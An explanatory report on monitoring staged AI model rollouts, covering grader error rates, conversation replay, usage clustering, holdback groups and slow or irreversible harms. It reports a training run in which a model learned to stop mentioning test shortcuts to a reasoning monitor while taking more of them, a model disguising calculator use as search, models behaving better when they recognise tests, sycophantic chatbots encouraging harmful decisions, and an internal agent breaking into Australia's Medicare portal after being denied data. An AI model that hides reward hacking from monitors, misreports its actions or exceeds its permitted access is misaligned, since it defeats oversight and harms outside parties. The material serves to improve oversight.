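A grader is a model or classifier that scores another model's outputs for a given fault. The company writes the criteria, such as whether an answer encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine, and runs the grader on a random sample of conversations from the canary and control groups. The rollout tool can then compare the share of flagged conversations in each group, much as it would compare the share of failed requests.

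Graders agree with people fairly well on ordinary chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong models matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. On harder material, people often disagree with each other too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58%. The test used just ten pairs, so the uncertainty is large (54–80% for the grader).

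Agreement with a reviewer is a poor measure of a grader when faults are rare. If a fault affects 0.07% of conversations, a grader that never flags anything will agree with a perfect reviewer 99.93% of the time. Engineers need to measure separately the grader's sensitivity, the share of faulty conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound conversations it leaves alone.

Graders also have known biases. The order in which two answers appear can affect the result of a comparison. Graders also tend to score their own text higher, which later research links to how familiar the text is to them. A grader can also be consistent without being right. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel. Several small graders from different model families sometimes match human judgments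 better than one large grader.

Few researchers check for these problems, even in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies that used graders. Only eight tested for specific biases, and only one of these looked at race, gender or income. The median study had two human evaluators.

### What a grader's mistakes cost

Suppose a fault affects 0.07% of conversations with the old version and 0.14% with the new one. With a perfect grader, the number of conversations needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, is roughly:

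16 × 0.00105 × 0.99895 ÷ 0.0007² ≈ 34,000

Here 0.00105 is the average of the two rates and 0.0007 is the difference between them.

Now suppose the grader catches 90% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 1.062% of the old version's conversations (0.9 × 0.07% + 0.01 × 99.93%) and 1.125% of the new version's. The difference shrinks only slightly, from 0.07 percentage points to 0.0623, a factor of 0.89 (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The false alarms are a bigger problem because they far outnumber the real faults and add a lot of random variation. The company now needs about 450,000 conversations per group.

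The two kinds of mistake are not equally costly:

| Grader | Flags, old version | Flags, new version | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.06% | 1.12% | 450,000 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 1.07% | 1.14% | 360,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.23% | 78,000 |

For a rare fault, it is therefore much more useful to reduce false alarms than to catch the last 10% of cases. One way is to have reviewers read the flagged conversations. If reviewers never made mistakes, about 38,000 conversations per group would be enough, and they would need to read only about 830 of them in total. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and privacy rules may limit what they can read.

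Grading two groups of 450,000 conversations at one cent each would cost $9,000, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Time matters more for smaller companies, because a canary group with 10,000 conversations a day would take 45 days to reach 450,000.

### Is 0.07% realistic?

The rate in this example is similar to one in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Only 0.01% of messages showed such signs. Both figures measure signs of distress among users, and the bad answers that a release team wants to detect are rarer still.

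Suppose 0.01% of messages show these signs and the old version answers one in ten of them badly, so the fault affects 0.001% of all messages. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 2.4 million messages per group with a perfect grader, and about two billion with the grader in the example. OpenAI illustrates the same problem with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

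It is far more efficient to find the relevant messages first and grade only the answers to those. Among messages from people in distress, the share of bad answers would rise from 10% to 20%, and the same grader could detect that increase with about 250 messages per group. The company would still have to search about 2.5 million messages per group to find them, and the search would produce false alarms. OpenAI similarly estimated that an update in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65% in difficult mental health conversations, not in all conversations.

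Even expert judgment is an imperfect standard, since psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether answers in sensitive conversations were desirable.

### When the grader treats the two versions differently

If a grader makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the mistakes do not make one version look worse than the other. If the versions are equally good, the expected difference in flags is zero. If one is worse, it is still expected to get more flags, but the difference is slightly too small.

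This changes when an update alters the answers in a way that affects the grader's false alarm rate. Suppose the new version writes longer and more cautious answers, and false alarms fall from 1% to 0.9% as a result. The grader then flags 1.02% of the new version's conversations, compared with 1.06% of the old version's, so the new version looks better even though its fault rate has doubled. If false alarms instead rise to 1.1% and the fault rate stays at 0.07%, a harmless update looks worse than the one that doubled the fault rate.

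More data makes these wrong conclusions more certain, as it did with users' ratings of flattering answers. A company can't easily check for the problem by labelling a random sample by hand, either. People would have to label about 166,000 conversations per group to reliably detect a change in false alarms from 1% to 1.1%. Reviewing only the flagged conversations works better, because it removes most false alarms from both groups, whatever their rate. The reviewers should not know which version wrote each answer.

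The grader may also miss more of the new version's faults because they are subtler. If it catches 45% of them instead of 90%, the measured fault rate stays the same even when the true rate has doubled. Engineers can check for this by rewriting known examples of the fault in the new version's style and measuring how many the grader still catches.

### How a signal can improve while behaviour gets worse

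Training can make a grader less sensitive. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a grader can read it for signs of a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

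The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty taught the model not to mention them.

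Suppose a company used a monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned and no others. The share of shortcuts it caught would have fallen from 88.8% to 63.6%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the monitor's count would have fallen by about 10%. A simpler program that counted suspicious words would have reported a drop of 61%.

This was a small run and not part of any released model, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. But it gives companies a good reason not to train a model against the same grader they later use to decide whether to release it. OpenAI made a similar mistake with thumbs-up ratings in 2025. A company can keep a separate grader for releases and check it against the model's actions as well as its stated reasons.

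### Replaying past conversations

Before any user receives the new version, a company can also have it rewrite the last answer in past conversations and look for faults in the results, as OpenAI does.

Replay is sound for the next answer because the model receives what a real user wrote. The first message in a conversation doesn't depend on which model will answer it, but later messages depend on the earlier answers. Suppose a man writes that he is furious with his sister, the old model suggests waiting a day, and he replies that he feels calmer. In a replay, the new model responds to that calmer message. After release, it might encourage his anger in its first answer, and his second message would then be different. A replay of the twentieth answer therefore tests the new model after nineteen answers from the old one, and can miss a fault that builds up gradually.

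In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how much changes in users' conversations affect the results for 20 kinds of fault. They replayed conversations that users had with GPT-5.2 and others that users had with GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.4 to write the answers both times. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the change in conversations, including users' reactions to the new model. The results differed by no more than a factor of about 2.5 for any fault. Replaying several turns did not improve the estimates much in early experiments.

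This is reassuring, but the two models were closely related, and the graders labelled only the last answer. Some harm may not be visible in any single answer. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversations.

Most of the largest errors occurred because the replay did not reproduce the live system accurately. The worst involved "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2. However, an automated search of replayed answers would have found this behaviour before it first appeared in GPT-5.1, even though nobody had listed it as a fault.

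For a release decision, the direction of a change matters more than the exact rate. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. But on average, replay was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same fault rates as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed. Williams and colleagues finalized their predictions before they saw the results, but they had improved the replay system after the model's release.

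Replay has another advantage, since models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave better in them as a result. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations.

The conversations Williams and colleagues used are not fully representative, because they came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data and excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. The average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44 when based on 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when based on OpenAI's own data.

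Replay is hardest for agents that edit files or send messages. If an unreleased model acts on real systems during a test, it can cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the systems' responses. At first, a model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator received a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

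A canary release would still be necessary even if replay were perfect. A single model's fault rates often varied more from week to week than they typically changed from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI also updated the system prompt. A control group that uses the old version at the same time removes much of this variation.

### Summaries of what users are doing

Graders and replay mostly look for faults that someone has already described, whereas Anthropic's Clio can reveal patterns that nobody has thought to look for. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *Clio* (2024) and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explain the steps:

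1. A model extracts a few facts from each conversation, such as the task and the language, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another checks the summary for private information.
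5. Staff explore the clusters on a map, from broad categories down to specific tasks.

In tests, Clio reconstructed a known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. *Clio* reports that Anthropic has used the tool to watch for unexpected problems when launching new abilities, and to find topics on which its safety classifiers flag too much or too little. The tool also revealed a network of automated accounts whose abuse could not be seen in any single conversation.

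In a rollout, engineers could run Clio on conversations from the canary and control groups and compare the clusters. If one group had a new cluster about ChatGPT-style praise or broken code, that would be a useful clue. But Clio's usual summaries describe what people ask for, so a model could give worse answers to the same questions without changing the clusters. To catch that, engineers would also have to extract facts about the answers.

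The minimum cluster size also hides rare faults. A fault that affects 0.07% of conversations produces 50 cases in about 71,000 conversations, and these meet a minimum of 50 only if they all fall in one cluster. If they are spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic reaches 50 cases only after about 1.4 million conversations. A lower minimum would reveal more faults but weaken privacy protection, which is already imperfect. *CLIOPATRA* describes ways to extract private information from such summaries.

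Summaries can give outsiders some access to evidence. In a pilot of a related system, Anthropic let outside researchers study patterns of use without giving them the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse its models, but it could not stop them from publishing inconvenient findings.

### Reports from users and expert testers

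User reports cost little to collect and can describe faults nobody expected, but they are much less useful for measuring a small change. Suppose a canary group has a million conversations, the fault doubles from 700 cases to 1,400, and 1% of affected users complain. The company receives 14 complaints about the fault instead of 7. If it also receives 1,000 complaints about other things, ordinary variation in the total easily hides the extra seven.

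Sorting complaints by subject helps, and a grader can do much of the sorting. The company can then use a few good reports to write criteria for a new grader and run it on both groups, so seven people who describe the same strange behaviour may be enough to start a proper comparison, though too few to prove anything.

Expert testers are better at noticing a change in the model's general manner, since they know how it should behave. In April 2025 they noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but managers overruled them. Testers can miss rare faults, however, because they can read only a limited number of conversations. A tester who reads 200 ordinary conversations has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 0.14% of them. Testers therefore need to choose difficult conversations, which do not show how common a fault will be in ordinary use.

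OpenAI used experts in this way in 2025. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers in serious mental health conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Such a review gives good evidence about difficult cases, but it takes so much skilled work that a company could hardly repeat it for every small update.

### Automatic rollback or a call to a person?

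A rollout tool for a web service can reverse a release without human approval. It is harder to decide whether a tool should be allowed to do this when it relies on graders.

The best argument for automatic rollback is that people find reasons to continue a rollout. They may have worked on the update for months, its ratings may be excellent, and the evidence of harm may come from a grader everyone knows is imperfect. A rule set in advance is harder to argue with, and it works at night and on weekends. A false alarm early in a rollout also does little harm, because few users have the new version.

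A company that watches for many kinds of fault will get many false alarms, as it would with a web service's metrics. Stricter alarm thresholds would reduce the number, but they would not help when a change in the model's style affects the grader. OpenAI says that occasional large errors in replay make it hard to know whether a predicted increase is real.

Rollback can also do harm. If the October 2025 update really reduced bad answers in mental health conversations by 65%, a rollback triggered by a grader's error would have returned vulnerable users to a worse model. A person checking the flagged answers can notice that the grader scored them wrongly.

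The choice of approach should depend on the size of the change. If the fault in the earlier example became ten times as common instead of twice, the same grader could detect it with about 6,700 conversations per group. False alarms would have to rise by more than half to produce the same result, which is less likely by accident. An automatic rollback is reasonable for a jump of that size, provided engineers have tested the grader on both versions' writing styles.

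For smaller changes, the tool should pause the rollout at its current percentage and send examples from both groups to a reviewer. The canary group stays on the new version during the pause, so the decision needs a deadline. If nobody responds within a few hours, the tool should return those users to the old version.

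## Slow harms, and what a rollback cannot undo

An accurate signal is of little use if it arrives after the rollout has finished, and even an immediate rollback can't undo what a user or agent has already done. Both problems are worse for AI models than for most web services, because people build habits around a chatbot over months, and agents act on systems that belong to others.

### Delay against bake time

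The delay of a harm is the time between exposure to the new version and the first measurable sign of the harm. A rollout step can reveal the harm only if the step's bake time is longer than this delay. The delay is a few seconds for a failed request, but it can be much longer if the harm develops slowly, or if it happens immediately but nobody notices.

Google's rule that a canary should last at least one unit of work is a useful starting point. For a program that encodes video, the unit is one film. For a chatbot, it depends on the harm:

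- **A reply.** If a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the whole fault is in one answer, and a grader could find it within minutes.
- **A conversation.** A model may resist a bad idea at first and give in after the user has repeated it ten times. The bake time then has to cover long conversations, including those that people resume days later.
- **Months of reliance.** Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every evening may gradually stop asking friends, even if every answer is acceptable.

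*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* supports the longer units. It describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and whose risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

For systems that process long jobs, Google advises keeping each job on machines from the same group, canary or control, from start to finish. To measure the effects of months of reliance in the same way, a company would have to keep each user on the same version for months, but an ordinary rollout moves the control group to the new version as soon as it seems safe.

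Suppose an update causes a harm that takes six weeks to appear, and a company with a million users releases it over two weeks:

| Day | Users on the new version | Longest exposure so far | Signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 (1%) | None | None |
| 4 | 50,000 (5%) | 3 days | None |
| 8 | 250,000 (25%) | 7 days | None |
| 15 | 1,000,000 (100%) | 14 days | None |
| 43 | 1,000,000 (100%) | 42 days | First signs, among the first 10,000 users |

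The update passes every step. When the first signs of harm appear, everyone has used the new version for at least four weeks and there is no control group left, so the harm may look like a seasonal change. Engineers can still compare the first users with the last, who should show the harm two weeks later. A faster rollout leaves less time for this comparison, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached everyone in about two days.

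The company could stay at 1% for six weeks instead. But OpenAI has recently changed the model behind ChatGPT roughly every six weeks. At that pace, a harm with a six-week delay would often appear just as the next version arrived, and the company might blame the wrong version.

### Studies of slow effects

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the study but socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent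 on it, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

It is hard to tell how much of this ChatGPT caused. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain the average changes, as the researchers acknowledge. People also chose how long to chat, and those becoming lonelier may have chatted more because of it. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the results may not apply to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

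In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about repeated use. They adjusted the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour toward the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a randomly assigned variant every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

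In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points higher for engagement, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people's sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking variants. Four weeks with these variants also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The relationship-seeking behaviour had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health over the month.

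A canary judged by first conversations would therefore have overestimated how much people would like the relationship-seeking variants and missed the growing attachment. Four weeks of ratings would still have favoured them, though by less. Interest in AI companionship is not necessarily harmful, but 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles dependence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking variant instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. Much of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study.

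Some effects on people's habits can be measured quickly. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people normally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The shift appeared early, so a company that surveyed its canary group might have noticed it before the end of a two-week rollout, even though it would not have appeared in the server's records.

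The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on how much time people spent with others. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially engaged with the chatbots at the second survey did spend less time with others in person, and they had lower well-being. Chatbots may take more than three weeks to displace human contact, or people with little company may use them more. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with others at the same point, so it can't show which came first. Also, 63% of the original participants did not take part in it.

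Case reports describe the most serious harms, but few reliable rates exist. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began to use a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 such cases, but that count does not show how common they are or which model version made them more likely.

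The evidence may also be in records that a company cannot search, such as patients' medical notes. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched more than three years of such notes for mentions of AI, then read the matches by hand.

A company can shorten the wait by testing for behaviour that tends to come before the harm. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals with chatbots. The model being tested writes the next reply to one of 677 conversation histories, and another model checks that reply for behaviours linked to delusions. Current chatbots still showed such behaviours. The test takes hours instead of weeks, but it has the same weakness as replay, because the earlier replies in the conversation were not written by the model being tested. It also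 covers only harms that researchers already know how to recognise.

### Long-term holdback groups

A long-term holdback group is a random sample of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. It preserves the control group that an ordinary rollout removes. The company can ask both groups about sleep, friendships or decisions they regret, and compare the answers.

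The group doesn't need to be large to detect common effects. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in people's satisfaction with their social contacts, which takes about 400 completed surveys per group to detect (16 ÷ 0.2²). If only 37% of people answered after a year, as in the Character.AI study, the company would need to invite about 1,100 per group. Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If a new version doubled the rate of a crisis from one in 10,000 users to two in 10,000, the company would need about 240,000 users per group and would have to learn of nearly every case.

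Keeping the old version has several costs:

- **Two models to run.** The old model needs its own servers, however few people use it, and engineers have to maintain both. Urgent security fixes must reach the holdback group too, so the old version can't stay completely unchanged.
- **Users who switch.** Some people will use the new version through another account or move to a competitor's chatbot. If 30% of the holdback group do the equivalent of switching to the new version, the measured effect shrinks by 30% and the company needs about twice as many people.
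- **Users who talk to each other.** People share answers and advice, so a new version can also affect the friends and colleagues of those who use it. If some of them are in the holdback group, the difference between the groups will usually look too small.
- **Benefits withheld.** If OpenAI had kept some people on the old version for six months after its October 2025 update, they would probably have received worse answers during a mental health crisis.

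At OpenAI's recent pace of updates, a six-month holdback group would miss about four of them. Comparing it with users who got the updates could reveal a gradual increase in sycophancy across those updates, but not which ones caused it. To judge each update separately, the company would need several holdback groups and several old models. Google advises against running even two canaries at once, because they can interfere with each other and are hard to keep track of.

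After the rollback of April 2025, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. A holdback group would help measure that, but people can be satisfied with a chatbot that harms them, such as a sycophantic one. So the company also has to ask about users' lives outside the chatbot, and it should end the comparison early if either version is clearly harming people.

### How much a company can reverse

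An effect is reversible if someone can restore the state that would have existed without the release. For an AI model, this ranges from changing a setting to trying to recall files that strangers have copied:

| Effect | Time needed to reverse it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Serving settings | Minutes | Someone must have saved the old settings |
| Model version | Hours to a day | The old model must still be available |
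| Stored memories and files | Days or longer, if possible | The company must know which version wrote them |
| Advice already followed | Sometimes never | The company rarely knows what people did |
| Actions in outside systems | Depends on the system's owner | The owner may not know that anything happened |
| Downloadable weights | Never | Anyone may have kept a copy |

Neither OpenAI's 24-hour rollback in April 2025 nor Tesla's overnight fix for false braking could have reversed a decision or a crash that had already happened.

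A faulty version can still affect users after a rollback through the memories it saved. Suppose a sycophantic version tells a user that quitting her job is a brilliant plan and saves a note that she has decided to resign. The company restores the old version, which reads the note the next day and helps her write her resignation letter. If every memory is labeled with the version that wrote it, engineers can find and remove the affected ones, but they will also delete useful notes. Files the faulty version wrote are harder to correct, because users may have edited them or built other work on them.

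People act on advice quickly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The company can tell users that an answer was wrong, which may prevent further harm if the message arrives in time, but it can't restore a job or repair a friendship that a user has already lost by following the advice.

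Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot roll it back. The developer can publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but those who prefer the old one can keep it, change it and pass it on. Releasing the weights to a small group first offers no protection either, since any member can publish a copy.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending on 19 June, Australian time, when it failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

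OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Staff there saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. The harm happened within about an hour, and almost all of the delay came from finding the breach and telling the right people.

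The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It served no customer traffic, so a calculation based on how many customers had the new version would have predicted no harm. The agency that runs the portal was not in any canary group and had not agreed to a test.

Switching the agent off would have stopped further intrusions, but OpenAI couldn't repair a server it did not own. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted data. Services Australia still had to investigate and secure the system itself, and could start only after OpenAI told it what had happened. In such cases, a company needs a reliable record of what its agents do in outside systems, and someone has to check it promptly.

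According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

### When withdrawing a model does harm

Taking a model away can also hurt people who rely on it. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o at the same time. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

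Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the days around the change. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Many people also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in the discussion, so they show the kinds of harm users felt but not how common those harms were.

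OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. If ChatGPT still had the 500 million users it had in April 2025, that would be half a million people. OpenAI had also used the extra six months to develop newer models with a warmer style and more control over tone.

Some older versions of GPT-4o remained available through the API. However, Wu notes that OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew, and it removed the alias for that version four days after the retirement. Users could then no longer get that version, even by paying for API access.

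If a model makes people dependent on it, they will be upset to lose it even if it does them no good, as some of the results from Kirk and colleagues suggest. Users' distress therefore does not prove that OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. But withdrawing a model is probably harder on users the longer they have had it. The April 2025 rollback removed a version that people had used for a few days, while the August change removed a model that some had used for more than a year. A company that discovers a slow harm late has more people to help and a harder time taking the model away.

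Rolling back a model may not restore users' earlier habits either. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional reliance on AI is path-dependent, meaning earlier use makes later use more likely. It cites the OpenAI and MIT experiment as its most direct evidence, but this support is weak because the experiment had no group without a chatbot. Still, a user who has stopped calling friends may not start again when the company rolls back the model.

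If the harm is not urgent, the company can reduce the shock by giving notice and letting people use both versions for a while. OpenAI offers some business customers a limited transition period of this kind, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When a version is clearly dangerous, the company may have to remove it at once and support the people who depended on it.

### Limiting what the first group can do

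A smaller first group reduces the number of irreversible harms but may not prevent them. Suppose each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of causing permanent damage in an outside system. A canary of 1,000 agents that runs for two weeks has about a 75% chance of causing such damage at least once. If the company extends the canary to six weeks to look for slow harms, the chance rises to about 98%.

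The company can therefore limit what the new version can do as well as how many people use it. For an agent, it could start with simulated systems, then allow access to a short list of real websites, and later allow actions that a person approves one by one. The network has to enforce these limits, because an instruction to the model may not be enough. The Medicare agent got in by making a server carry out commands sent through a public reporting interface. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was reviewing its agents' internet access during training and evaluation.

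Other effects need different limits. A new chatbot version can save its memories separately until the bake time ends, so that engineers can discard them without losing older ones. The company can also keep sending medical questions to the old version while the new one handles recipes and travel plans. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through an API for several months, while they can still withdraw it.

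Slow harms are harder to limit by restricting exposure. A company could give each person the new version for only a week and then move to another group, but then nobody would use it long enough to reveal a harm that takes six weeks to develop. To find such a harm, some people have to use the new version for at least six weeks, preferably volunteers who know about the risk and whom researchers contact regularly.

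Every limit also makes the first group less representative. An agent that has only read approved websites gives little evidence about what it will do when it can send payments, so lifting that limit needs its own small first group and bake time.
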